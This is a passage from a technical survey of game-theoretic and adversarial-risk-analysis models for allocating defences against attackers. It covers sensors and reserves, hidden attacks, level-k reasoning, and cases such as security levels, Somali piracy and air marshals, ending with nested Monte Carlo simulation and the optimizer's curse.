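Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues state the result as a theorem for all parameter values, but their proof doesn't establish it. They show that a better sensor raises the belief after an alarm, and infer that the defender will want to make compromise less likely in the first place. They overlook that a better sensor also lowers the belief after silence, and that the average belief over alarms and silences always equals the prior. They also don't weigh the extra hardening against the reserve it would use up. Their numerical check, with a budget of 10 and a range of sensor rates, agrees with the theorem but supports it only for the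 parameters they tried.

The claim is false for some values that the model allows. One counterexample keeps the two identical computers and $\varepsilon=1$ but gives each computer its own clean-up capacity ($\delta=1$), with a budget of 3 and attacker effort of 0.25 on each. With useless sensors, the best plan is to spend everything on hardening, at an expected cost of 0.571; holding back 0.3 would raise the cost to 0.584. With perfect sensors, holding back 0.3 lowers it to 0.558. Here the defender can manage without a reserve, but good sensors make one worth having, much as in the two-site example. The direction of the effect depends on how quickly extra reserve loses its value, so an analyst has to compute it for each case.

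They also argue that better sensors help mainly by encouraging more hardening, not by making the response more precise. The first two-computer example contradicts this, because almost all of the reduction in expected cost comes from sending the reserve to the right computer. Perfect sensors cut the expected cost from 0.74 to 0.63 with the original hardening plan, and adjusting the plan only lowers it to 0.62.

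Their finding about where sensors are most useful is more interesting. In a numerical example with two computers and perfect sensors, the percentage saving is greatest when the prior probability of compromise is about 0.1. A defender who expects a compromise will send help anyway, but she would neglect a computer that is probably safe. (The accompanying theorem contradicts itself, since it has the saving both rise steeply from zero and fall everywhere, so the numerical result is the better guide.)

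This model holds the attacker's effort $Y_i$ constant, so he doesn't move it to another computer when the defender hardens one. The paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work. An earlier paper, *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests* (Paarporn and Xu, 2024), lets the attacker divide his effort freely but gives the defender no signals. She gets no new information after the attack, so she can decide on the reserve at the same time as the hardening without doing worse, and the game has a unique equilibrium with an explicit formula. In equilibrium, he spreads his effort in proportion to each computer's value multiplied by its expected recovery time. The stronger he is, the more of her budget she holds for recovery, and beyond a certain strength she spends nothing on hardening.

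### When the attack is hidden

An adaptive attacker and an unreliable signal together cause a difficulty that neither causes alone. In the earlier two-site example, the defender has hardened A once and holds one unit in reserve. Before any response, the expected loss is 4 if the attacker chooses A and 4.8 if he chooses B. Sending the reserve unit to the attacked site halves the loss. Every attack now produces a signal that points to the attacked site 80% of the time, and the defender must send the unit to one site or the other.

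If the defender believes with probability $b$ that the attacker attacked A, sending the unit there saves 2 with probability $b$, and sending it to B saves 2.4 with probability $1-b$. She should choose A if $2b>2.4(1-b)$, that is, if $b$ is above 6/11, or about 0.55. To find $b$ after a signal for A, she needs to know how often he attacks A, which depends on how he expects her to respond to the signal. Backward induction starts with her response, but she can't work that out without already knowing how often he attacks A.

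No pair of fixed choices is stable either. If he always attacks A, she will send the unit to A whatever the signal, and he would do better to attack B. The same reasoning rules out always attacking B. He therefore has to randomise between A and B, which he will do only if her response makes the two equally good for him.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that he attacks A and $f$ the probability that she follows a signal for A. Assume for now that she always follows a signal for B. An attack on A produces a signal for A with probability 0.8, so the unit reaches A with probability $0.8f$. An attack on B produces a signal for B with probability 0.8, and even after a misleading signal for A she sends the unit to B with probability $1-f$. The expected losses are

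$$L_A=4-2(0.8f)=4-1.6f,$$

$$L_B=4.8-2.4\big(0.8+0.2(1-f)\big)=2.4+0.48f.$$

He will randomise only if the two are equal, which gives $f=1.6/2.08=10/13$. The loss is then $36/13$, or about 2.77, wherever he attacks.

She in turn will randomise after a signal for A only if both responses are equally good, so her belief must be exactly 6/11. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{0.8\alpha}{0.8\alpha+0.2(1-\alpha)}=\frac{6}{11},$$

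and therefore $\alpha=3/13$. It remains to check the assumption about B. After a signal for B, her belief that he attacked A is only 0.07, far below 6/11, so she does follow it.

In this equilibrium the defender ignores nearly a quarter of the signals for A, although the sensor is right 80% of the time. Attacks on A are rare, so almost half of all signals for A are false. If she followed every signal, the attacker would always attack B and her loss would be 2.88. The equilibrium loss would be 3.27 if the sensor were right only half the time and 2.40 if it were always right.

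Breaking the circle by estimating how often the attacker attacks A and treating the estimate as fixed can go badly wrong, even when the estimate is correct. If the defender takes 3/13 as given, then after a signal for A she expects the same loss whether she sends the unit to A or B. If she therefore always sends it to B, he can switch to attacking A, and her loss rises to 4.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, call this mistake *unsafe* solving and demonstrate it with a coin game. The first player sees how a coin has landed and either sells it or plays on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the guess is wrong and loses a dollar if it is right. Selling earns the first player 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. The second player's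 best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Swapping the two selling values raises this to three-quarters, even though the payoffs for guessing stay the same. In the same way, the right response to a signal for A depends on what the attacker could have gained at B.

If the second player instead fixes a belief, the same problem can arise as at the two sites. Suppose that in an earlier approximate solution, the first player plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Heads is then more likely, so the second player always guesses heads. The first player can exploit this by playing on only with tails. Other researchers had already proposed a safe method, in which the calculation lets the opponent decline the smaller game and take what the earlier solution would have yielded. Brown and Sandholm built on this method, and their own techniques became a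 key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker.

### Solving the attack and the response together

For a case as small as the two sites there is no need for an earlier solution to improve on. The analyst can choose the whole response rule at once, so as to make the worst attack as harmless as possible. Write $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the probabilities of following each signal. The problem is to minimise $z$ subject to

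$$4-2\big[0.8f_A+0.2(1-f_B)\big]\le z,$$

$$4.8-2.4\big[0.8f_B+0.2(1-f_A)\big]\le z,$$

with both probabilities between 0 and 1. Each constraint requires the loss from one attack to be no more than $z$. This is a *linear programme*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast and reliable software exists. The solution is $f_A=10/13$, $f_B=1$ and $z=36/13$. The solver also reports a weight on each constraint, and these weights are the attacker's probabilities, 3/13 and 10/13.

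The hardening can stay outside this calculation. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) gives the rule for separating one part of a game from the rest, which is that situations a player cannot tell apart must be in the same part. An attack on A and an attack on B may look the same to the defender when she responds, so her response and the attacker's choice of target must be solved together. But both sides have seen the hardening, so each hardening plan begins a separate game. The analyst solves one linear programme per plan and picks the plan with the smallest $z$. If the attacker could not see the hardening, it would have to go into the joint problem as well.

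For the two sites, the plan changes to holding both units, which gives an expected loss of 2.62 instead of the 2.77 from hardening A once. Every attack now produces a signal, so a reserve unit that always goes to A does exactly what a unit of hardening there would do. The defender therefore gives up nothing by waiting, and she can sometimes use the unit better at B.

Hardening regains its advantage when some attacks produce no signal. If 30% produce none, as in the original example, the expected loss is 3.97 with both units in reserve, 4 with both sites hardened, and 3.32 with A hardened once and one unit held in reserve. The last of these is the original plan, and it is again the best. Its expected loss was 3.12 when detection also revealed the site, so unreliable information about the attack's direction raises its expected loss by 0.20.

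The equilibrium response rule also tolerates some error in the estimate that the signal is right 80% of the time. If the true figure is 70% and every attack produces a signal, the defender loses at most 2.95 under this rule, compared with 2.94 under the best possible rule. She does not need to know what the attacker believes about her sensor, because her rule makes the loss the same whichever site he attacks.

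The linear programme assumes that the attacker's gains are exactly the defender's losses. If the attacker has other aims, the analyst can still avoid the circularity, provided the defender can commit to a response rule. An attacker who knows the rule faces an ordinary decision problem with uncertain observations, which the analyst can solve for each rule the defender might adopt.

Chang, Erera and White (2014), in *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games*, do this for the manager of a liquid-egg plant facing an attacker who wants to put a toxin into the product. She can run the plant at full production with low alert or at lower production with high alert, and each side gets unreliable information about the other. Of her 64 simple policies, five are worth considering, because no other policy is better on both productivity and safety. The safest of the five gives up 31% of the output,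 and the most productive is seven times as vulnerable as the safest. Chang and colleagues show that better observations never leave the attacker worse off. They don't show the same for the manager, and they cite counterexamples to the general claim that better information improves performance.

### More stages, with secrets on both sides

The two sides' reasoning becomes more circular when the contest has several stages and each action reveals information. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies intruders who pose as ordinary users for a long time. The defender doesn't know whether a user is legitimate or an attacker, and the user doesn't know whether the defender's defences are sophisticated or primitive.

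The case study has three stages. The user emails people in the company, then seeks higher privileges on the computer he has reached, and finally sends commands to the sensors of a chemical plant, modelled by the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation for testing industrial control. At each stage the user and the defender act at the same time, and each sees the other's action one stage later. Legitimate users also ask for privileges and encrypt their commands, so a single suspicious action doesn't prove that the user is an attacker. The defender therefore has to revise her belief about the user at each stage. Restricting a legitimate user by mistake interferes with his work.

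A solution to such a game is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Each side's beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the strategies both sides use, and each side's strategy must be the best way to continue from every stage, given those beliefs. The 2026 paper *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* imposes the same conditions on a game in which the defender knows which asset is the real one and the attacker tries to infer it from the history of play.

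The difficulty is that beliefs run forward from the first stage and strategies run backward from the last. Huang and Zhu alternate between the two:

1. Guess each side's beliefs at every stage.
2. Work backward from the last stage, finding both sides' strategies under those beliefs.
3. Work forward from the first stage, updating the beliefs according to the new strategies.
4. Stop if neither side could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. Otherwise return to step 2.

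In step 2, Huang and Zhu solve for both sides' strategies together at each stage. Alternating best responses would not work. At the two sites, a defender who expected an attack on B would send the unit there, the attacker would switch to A, the defender would follow, and the calculation would never settle. Even with the joint step, they accept an approximate equilibrium where they cannot guarantee an exact one. They report that the procedure converges quickly in the case study, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that it will in general.

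In Huang and Zhu's results, the defender does best when she knows who the user is. If the attacker can conceal his type and has done his reconnaissance well, a sophisticated defender loses $55,570 relative to that best case. If she also conceals her own type, the loss falls to $35,570, because the attacker is more cautious when he may be facing strong defences. Preventing useful reconnaissance raises her payoff by up to 41%. Defending only at the last stage is usually too late. These figures depend on the payoffs Huang and Zhu had to assign to each action, and they describe assigning them as the main challenge of their approach.

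Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also assumes that both sides agree on how the game works, including how accurate the sensors are. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) drops this assumption and uses a different solution concept, the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which allows each side to hold a mistaken model of the game and of the other's strategy.

### Turning missed detections to advantage

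When a sensor misses an attacker, he may not know he was missed, and the defender can take advantage of that. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to drones that search for poachers at night in a South African park. A drone cannot stop a poacher, but it can alert nearby rangers and switch on its lights to warn him that they are coming. Image-recognition software analyses the drone's thermal video and sometimes fails to detect him. The model leaves out false alarms, on the grounds that people can check the video when the software reports a detection.

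If the drone's lights came on only after a detection, a poacher who saw no lights would know he was safe. The defender can do better by sometimes switching them on when the software has found nobody. Suppose a poacher would lose as much from capture as he would gain from success, and a ranger catches him after every detection unless he runs. If the chance of detection is 70%, the defender can show the lights every time, because a poacher who sees them still faces a 70% chance of capture and so runs. If the chance is 30%, she can show them after at most three in every seven misses. If she showed them more often, he would do better to ignore them.

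Committing in advance helps the defender here too. On any particular night she loses nothing by switching the lights on and hoping they scare a poacher away, but if she always did so, a poacher facing a poor detector would ignore them. Bondi and colleagues therefore have her fix the whole rule in advance, including where rangers go when no drone has detected anyone. Sending a ranger to check a site where no one has been detected is the other way she compensates for missed detections.

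The method, which allows for missed detections, was tested on randomly generated maps with ten targets, one ranger and three drones. As the probability of a miss rose from 0 to 0.9, the defender's expected utility fell by 12% under the method's plan and by 210% under a plan that assumed perfect detection (utility can be negative here). The poacher exploited the second plan by choosing a site that had a drone with probability 0.68, compared with 0.19 under the plan that allowed for misses. In a simulation based on a real park, with a 30% chance of a miss, the defender did worse by assuming perfect detection than by having no drones.

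The defender doesn't need a very precise estimate of the miss rate. In most of the cases Bondi and colleagues examined, an error of 0.1 or 0.2 changed her expected utility by no more than about 5 or 6%. But what she should buy can still depend on the miss rate. In their comparison, a team of three rangers and two or three drones did better than a team of four rangers and no drones when the drones missed 30% of poachers, but worse when they missed 80%.

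## Forecasting an attacker whose aims are uncertain

Backward induction requires the attacker's best response, which depends on his utilities and beliefs. A defender can treat these as known, prepare for the attack that would hurt her most, or put a probability distribution on them and use it to forecast his choice.

### Known, worst-case and uncertain attackers

The two-site example, in which site A is worth 10 to the defender and site B is worth 6, shows how much the choice matters. Her best plan against an attacker who wants to maximize her loss was to use one unit to harden A and hold the other in reserve, which gave an expected loss of 3.12.

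Suppose an informant tells her that the attacker values A only four-fifths as much as B. If she treats this as known, she should hold both units in reserve. He will attack B, and her expected loss will be 2.28. But if he really values A slightly more than B, he will attack A, and her expected loss will be 3.80.

The defender can treat the payoffs as known only if she has the attacker's utility for every outcome and his own estimates of his chances. This approach is defensible when he operates like a business whose costs and revenue outsiders can estimate. Wang and Neil (2021) use a single predicted cost and a single predicted gain for the attacker in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*. They point out that the resulting plan may not be an equilibrium, because the real attacker may differ from the predicted one.

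Worst-case planning needs only the defender's own losses and a list of possible attacks. Hardening A and holding one unit keeps her expected loss to 3.12 whichever site the attacker prefers. That guarantee is attractive when she knows almost nothing about him or could not survive a wrong forecast. But worst-case planning can also use her resources poorly. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that it makes her protect against the most damaging attack, when opponents are often less ruthless or calculating than it assumes.

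To make a forecast, she needs probability distributions. Suppose she thinks A could be worth anything from nothing to twice as much as B to the attacker, with every ratio equally likely. If she leaves both sites open and holds both units, he attacks A half the time, and her expected loss is 3.04. If she hardens A once, he would attack it only if he valued it at more than twice B, so he always attacks B and she loses 3.12. Holding both units therefore has a slightly lower expected loss, but only if the chance of an attack on A is no more than about 55%, and she loses 3.80 if he does attack A. With information this vague, many defenders would sensibly keep the guarantee.

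### From guesses about aims to a forecast of attacks

*Adversarial risk analysis* is decision analysis for one player, who forecasts the opponent's choice from her uncertainty about his aims and beliefs. The forecast usually comes from simulation:

1. Fix a defence plan.
2. Draw an attacker, by picking one utility function and one set of beliefs at random from the defender's distributions.
3. Solve his problem. Find the attack that gives this particular attacker the highest expected utility against the plan.
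4. Record his choice, then repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Use the share of simulated attackers who chose each attack as its probability.

The defender does this for every plan. If $a_i^*(x)$ is the choice of the $i$-th of $n$ simulated attackers against hardening $x$, the forecast is

$$\hat p(a\mid x)=\frac{\#\{i:\,a_i^*(x)=a\}}{n},$$

and she picks the $x$ that minimises $\sum_a \hat p(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_D[L\mid x,a]$. At the two sites, an attacker drawn with a ratio of 1.3 attacks A if both sites are open and B if she has hardened A. One drawn with a ratio of 0.6 attacks B in both cases. The attack probabilities thus change with the hardening.

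Each simulated attacker makes a definite choice, and the probabilities reflect only the defender's uncertainty about which attacker she faces. Paté-Cornell and Guikema had earlier proposed a shortcut that used one estimate of the attacker's utilities and made each attack's probability proportional to its expected utility for him. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the best attack, even if the second best were nearly as good.

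The defender may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions. Banks and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to several types of attacker, for example one-third each to one who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not reason strategically, and one who assumes that the defender does not reason strategically. Step 2 then begins by drawing the attacker's type from these probabilities.

### Ten security protocols

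*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the forecast changes the decision. A company worth €7 million must choose one of ten levels of computer security, numbered 0 to 9. Level 0 costs €50,000 and each further level adds €50,000. If a hacker gets in, the company loses its whole value. The hacker's chance of success is 50% at level 0 and 40% at level 1, then falls by five percentage points per level to 5% at level 8, and is 1% at level 9. He sees the level before he decides whether to attack.

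A successful attack earns the attacker €1.97 million after costs, and a failed one loses him €530,000. His utility from a gain of $c$ million euros is $\exp(e\,c)$, where $e$ measures his appetite for risk. An attacker with $e$ near zero cares only about his average gain, while one with a high $e$ will accept a low chance of success for a large gain. The company is averse to risk, and Ekin and colleagues model its disutility from a cost of $c$ million euros as $\exp(0.4c)$.

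They first treat the attacker as known, with $e=1$ and the same success probabilities as the company's. He then attacks whenever his chance of success is above about 6%, so level 8 is the lowest level that deters him. The company chooses level 8 for €450,000 and expects no attack, so spending another €50,000 on level 9 would bring no benefit.

They then tested this answer against 10,000 variations of the attacker. They drew $e$ uniformly between 0 and 2 and slightly varied his estimates of success (at level 8, by about 0.7 percentage points either way). Level 8 was best in only 25% of the runs, while level 9 was best in 42% and level 7 in 16%. In a third of the runs, level 8 did much worse than the best level, and in the worst case its expected utility was 42.5% lower.

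Ekin and colleagues call these perturbations small. The changes to the probabilities are small, but $e$ ranges from zero to double its original value, and that variation accounts for nearly all of the result. With the success probabilities held fixed, the weakest level that deters the attacker depends on $e$ as follows.

| Attacker's appetite for risk, $e$ | Weakest level that deters him | Share of the range 0 to 2 |
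|---|---|---|
| below 0.06 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.06 to 0.33 | 6 | 13% |
| 0.33 to 0.66 | 7 | 17% |
| 0.66 to 1.15 | 8 | 25% |
| above 1.15 | 9 | 42% |

The last column nearly reproduces the simulated frequencies. The company's best plan therefore depends on a number that describes a stranger's taste for gambling.

In the full analysis, Ekin and colleagues include this uncertainty in the company's decision. They again draw $e$ uniformly between 0 and 2. They draw the hacker's estimate of his chances from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an uncertain probability, centred on the company's own figure. With these inputs, the company now chooses level 9, where the chance of an attack is about 4%, compared with about 40% at level 8.

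Level 9 is the best choice because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. A company that buys one level too many wastes €50,000. If it buys level 8 and the hacker attacks anyway, it faces a 5% chance of losing everything, which, given its risk aversion, is as bad as a certain loss of €1.88 million. The extra €50,000 is therefore worth paying if the chance of an attack at level 8 exceeds about 3%. In the analysis with a known attacker, that chance was zero because $e=1$ is below the threshold of 1.15.

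The company would also choose level 9 if it assumed that an attack would come whatever it did. But if it knew enough about the attacker to rule out values of $e$ above 0.75, the chance of an attack at level 8 would fall below 1%. Level 8 would then be the better choice, although the company would still choose level 9 if it assumed the worst.

### When the attacker must forecast the response

The company in this example makes only one decision, and the hacker sees it. In Rios and Rios Insua's defend-attack-defend version, the defender acts again after the attack, so the attacker has to predict that second action.

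With known payoffs this adds little. Her best response to each outcome is $y^*(x,\omega)$, the attacker can work it out as well as she can, and ordinary backward induction applies. Without that assumption, each simulated attacker needs three things: a utility $u_A(a,\omega,y)$, probabilities $p_A(\omega\mid x,a)$ for the outcome of his attack, and probabilities $p_A(y\mid x,a,\omega)$ for her response. He chooses the attack that maximises

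$$\sum_{\omega}p_A(\omega\mid x,a)\sum_{y}p_A(y\mid x,a,\omega)\,u_A(a,\omega,y).$$

The defender draws all three inputs to the attacker's problem from her distributions, solves the problem and records the attack he would choose. To solve it, she averages first over her possible responses and then over outcomes, and then compares attacks. In her own problem she still uses $y^*$, since she knows how she would respond, so her actual response can differ from what the attacker expects.

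*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Sevillano et al., 2012) applies this to the owner of a Spanish tuna-fishing ship that has to pass Somalia. She can sail unprotected, hire one or two armed guards, or take the long route round the Cape of Good Hope. The pirates see her choice and can then attack her ship, one of three others nearby, or none. If they hijack her ship, she can refuse their demands, pay a ransom of €2.3 million or ask the Navy to intervene.

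The owner values the ship at €7 million and each life at €2.04 million. If she sailed without guards and did not respond to a hijacking, she would expect to lose the ship and four of the crew, a total of €15.16 million. Calling the Navy would cost €4.28 million, including €4.08 million for two deaths. Sevillano and colleagues assume that a successful hijacking kills any guards on board.

For the pirates, a ransom is worth €2.27 million after expenses and a ship they can keep is worth €0.97 million. A failed attack costs them €0.53 million and a naval rescue costs them €1.28 million. The owner thinks they like risk, but does not know how much. She also thinks they expect a tough response from her if her first move is tough. On average, her simulated pirates put the chance that she would call the Navy at 33% if she has no guards, 59% with one guard and 90% with two. The last column gives the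 forecast from this simulation.

| First decision | Cost (€ million) | Chance that an attack succeeds | Forecast chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guards | 0 | 0.40 | 0.1931 |
| One guard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0181 |
| Two guards | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Cape route | 0.50 | – | – |

Sevillano and colleagues solve the owner's problem for three degrees of risk aversion. At the two lower degrees, she should hire one guard and pay the ransom if pirates take the ship anyway. At the highest, she should send the ship round the Cape.

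The best plan depends heavily on the forecast. Historical data put the chance of an attack at 0.5%. If the owner had used that figure for every plan, sailing without guards would have been best at all three degrees of risk aversion. One guard is worth hiring when the chance of an attack on an unguarded ship is above about 5%. The forecast of 19% is well above that, but it assumes the pirates are choosing among just four ships. Sevillano and colleagues note that it would fall if there were more.

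The most cautious owner's choice of the Cape is less well supported. Two guards would be better for her if the chance of an attack with them were below about 1 in 17,000. The simulated chance is 1 in 5,000, but nobody can judge pirates' behaviour precisely enough to tell those two chances apart.

The pirates' expectations also differ from what the owner would do. Her best response to a hijacking is to pay in every case, so pirates who understood her position would expect a ransom from every success. With that expectation and the other inputs unchanged, the chance of an attack would rise from 19% to roughly 70% without guards and from 2% to roughly 10% with one guard. One guard would remain the best plan for the less cautious owners, though two would be nearly as good. Much of the deterrence in the original forecast therefore comes from the pirates' mistaken fear of the Navy, which they could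 lose after a few ransoms are paid.

### What he thinks she thinks

The owner directly guessed what the pirates believed about her. She could instead have derived these beliefs by modelling how the pirates would analyse her decision, but then she would also have had to model how they thought she forecast them, and so on without end. The problem is worse when the attacker cannot see the hardening, because he then has to forecast both of the defender's decisions.

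*Level-k reasoning* limits how deeply a player reasons about the opponent's reasoning to a fixed number of levels. A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is level 1, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) uses the same scheme for a bidder who must guess a rival's bid.

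If a defender can guard only one of the two sites, which one to guard depends on the attacker's level of reasoning. As before, a guard stops 80% of attacks, an attack on the unguarded site always succeeds, and the attacker can't see where the guard is. A level-0 attacker attacks the more valuable site, A, so a level-1 defender guards A. A level-2 attacker expects this and attacks B, so a level-3 defender guards B, and a level-4 attacker returns to A.

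The recommendation flips each time the attacker's level rises by two, so a defender who overestimates her opponent's depth can do as badly as one who underestimates it. If she is unsure of the level, she can assign a probability to each possibility. When she considers only levels 0 and 2, guarding A is better if she gives level 0 a probability above 0.375. She can base these probabilities partly on experiments, which according to Banks and colleagues show that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

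In Rios and Rios Insua's approach, the defender keeps adding levels to the analysis as long as she has information for them, rather than fixing the depth in advance. At the first level where she has none, she uses a distribution that favours no answer, then checks whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she needs more intelligence before she can rely on the result.

In one example, a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, while terrorists decide, without knowing its choice, whether to attempt a hijacking. The government thinks that 80% of the threat comes from a group able to analyse its decision. It doesn't know how likely this group thinks the government considers a hijacking, so it lets that probability take any value from 0 to 1. Working back from there, the simulation gives an 84% chance that this group attempts a hijacking. The government cannot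 say how the other group reasons, so it assumes that they think marshals are about 75% likely. The simulation gives a 39% chance that this second group attempts a hijacking.

The weighted forecast of an attempt is 75%. At that probability, using marshals has an expected utility of 74.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 45.9 for not using them. Marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above 31%. They would therefore still be the better choice even if the whole threat came from the second group, and the arbitrary distribution underlying the analysis does little harm.

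### Are the distributions only guesses?

Critics say that relying on subjective beliefs undermines the results of adversarial risk analysis, because these beliefs often rest on unjustified assumptions and directly affect how good the recommended defence is. Rajala (2026), who cites these critics in *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment*, applied the method to two small organisations, a water utility and a nursing home, and reports considerable difficulty in choosing the inputs.

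Any method that estimates the chance of an attack needs judgements of this kind. This method's judgements concern the attacker's aims and beliefs, which experts can discuss separately and need not guess again for each defence plan. It also needs fewer judgements than a full game-theoretic treatment. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), it requires $n-1$ distributions in a game with $n$ players moving at the same time, while a *Bayesian game*, the standard model of players with private information, requires $n(n-1)$.

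The main way to handle this uncertainty is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the inputs and checks whether the recommended decision stays the same. For the nursing home, Rajala first assumed that an attacker would get past the login checks about 10% of the time, then raised the figure one percentage point at a time. Apart from some random switching between plans of nearly equal value, the recommendation stayed the same until the figure reached 28%, when it became worth buying better monitoring software.

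The value of such a test depends on which inputs it varies. Ekin and colleagues repeated their forecast for the ten protocols with much more uncertainty about the hacker's estimates of success (more than fifty times the variance). Level 9 was still best, and they call the solution stable. But they didn't change the distribution of the hacker's appetite for risk, the input that matters most. A thorough test would have capped $e$ at different values and shown that the recommendation returns to level 8 when the cap is low enough.

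Game theorists have a different complaint, that forecasting an opponent from private guesses abandons the consistency that an equilibrium provides. For two-stage sequential play, in which the defender moves and the attacker responds after seeing her move, Banks and colleagues show that nothing is lost. A Bayesian game gives the attacker a *type* $\tau$, which fixes his utilities and beliefs, and a probability distribution $\pi$ over types. Let $\ell(x,a)$ be the defender's expected loss from attack $a$ on plan $x$. In the Bayesian game she minimises the left-hand side of

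$$\int \ell\big(x,a^*(x,\tau)\big)\,\pi(\tau)\,d\tau=\sum_a \ell(x,a)\,\Pr\{a^*(x,\tau)=a\}.$$

The right-hand side groups all the types that choose the same attack. The probability in it is the forecast from adversarial risk analysis, with each simulated attacker corresponding to a type. Both methods therefore recommend the same plan.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't improve the guesses, since a Bayesian game also needs $\pi$ as an input. The match can fail when both sides move at once, and the proof doesn't cover a second move by the defender. In the piracy case, the pirates expect a response that the owner would never choose, which an equilibrium would not allow.

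Another objection to level-k reasoning is that it oversimplifies the attacker. Its supporters answer that it is practical. Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, find that it needs only modest computation and few expert judgements, and that it can handle defences the attacker sees only in part. Weighting several levels gives a less crude model of the attacker, but the defender then needs a separate set of judgements for each level. For this reason, Rajala used only one kind of reasoning.

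*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who stops at level 1 because he cannot reason further from one who stops there because he believes that the defender does not reason about him. The second attacker will change his behaviour once he has seen the defender anticipate him, so a forecast based on his past attacks will fail when she begins to rely on it.

If the defender can put limits on an unknown quantity but has no basis for assigning probabilities within them, she can combine the forecast with worst-case planning. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* does this with level-k players who each guard against the worst value within the limits. For the ten protocols, a company that trusted the success probabilities would choose level 9 if it knew only that $e$ lies between 0 and 2, and level 8 if it knew only that $e$ lies between 0 and 1.

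## Simulating one problem inside another

Short formulas gave the expected losses in the two-site example, but realistic cases seldom allow this. In one case from Ekin and colleagues, a competitor may flood a company's website with traffic on up to 30 days, to make the site unreachable and win the company's customers. The company's loss depends on the volume of traffic, how long each flood lasts and how quickly customers leave, all of which are random. An analyst can estimate the expected loss by *Monte Carlo simulation*, drawing many random outcomes and averaging the losses. But the competitor's choice also depends on expected values, so the analyst has to simulate the competitor's problem inside the company's.

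### The nested procedure and its cost

The company can buy one of 40 levels of protection, from 0 to 195 gigabits per second in steps of 5, and the competitor can attack on any number of days from 0 to 30. Let $D$ be the set of defence plans and $A$ the set of attacks, so $|D|=40$ and $|A|=31$. The analyst chooses three sample sizes. $J$ is the number of simulated attackers for each plan, $Q$ is the number of outcomes each attacker uses to judge one attack, and $P$ is the number of outcomes the analyst uses to estimate the defender's loss under one plan.

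```
for each defence plan x in D:
    for i = 1 to J:
        draw an attacker: one utility function, one set of beliefs
        for each attack a in A:
            draw Q outcomes from his beliefs, given x and a
            score[a] = his average utility over these Q outcomes
        choice[i] = the attack with the highest score
    forecast = share of the J choices that fell on each attack
    for k = 1 to P:
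        draw an attack from the forecast
        draw an outcome from the defender's beliefs, given x and that attack
    loss[x] = average loss over these P outcomes
return the plan x with the smallest loss[x]
```

Ekin and colleagues count the draws as

$$|D|\times\big[J\times(|A|\times Q+2)+2P\big].$$

The 2 inside the round brackets counts the draws of the attacker's utility function and his beliefs, and $2P$ counts an attack and an outcome in each pass of the last loop. With $J=Q=P=1{,}000$, the total is about 1.24 billion draws, of which only 80,000 belong to the defender's own loss. At ten million simple draws a second, the calculation takes about two minutes. If each draw is a run of a network simulator that takes a tenth of a second, it takes almost four years. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, uses simulation to approximate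 the best decision when the range of decisions is too large for an exact solution.

A response stage multiplies the number of draws needed. Suppose the defender has ten possible responses, their results are also uncertain, and she needs 1,000 draws to judge each one. If every simulated attacker works out the defender's best response to every outcome he draws, each of the 1.24 billion draws requires another 10,000, for a total of about 12 trillion. The analyst can avoid most of this work when there are few distinct outcomes. If there are four, the analyst can solve the response once for each combination of plan, attack and outcome, store the answers, and look them up. That takes about 50 million draws.

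### How sampling errors lead to wrong plans

The last loop of the procedure needs only one outcome per attack, but each simulated attacker needs $Q$ outcomes per attack. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) explain why in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*. An average of averages is still an average, so the analyst can estimate it by drawing an attack and an outcome together. But the attacker picks the highest of several averages, and there is no such shortcut for a maximum.

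A simple Monte Carlo average is unbiased, and its typical error, the *standard error*, halves when the number of draws quadruples. The maximum of several such averages is too high on average, because an attack whose score is overestimated is more likely to have the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 0.1, the average excess is about 0.056 for two equally good attacks and about 0.21 for 31.

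Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study the same effect in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and when the estimates have a standard error of 1, the highest averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original figures. If one of the two attacks is truly better by 0.2, the excess falls from 0.056 to 0.005.

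The effect on the defender's estimate depends on which numbers the analyst reuses. Suppose the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss. If the analyst takes the attacker's highest score as the defender's expected loss, every plan looks worse than it is. In the procedure above, the analyst reuses only the attacker's choice and draws new outcomes to estimate the loss. The plan then looks safer than it is, because the simulated attacker sometimes picks the second-best attack by mistake.

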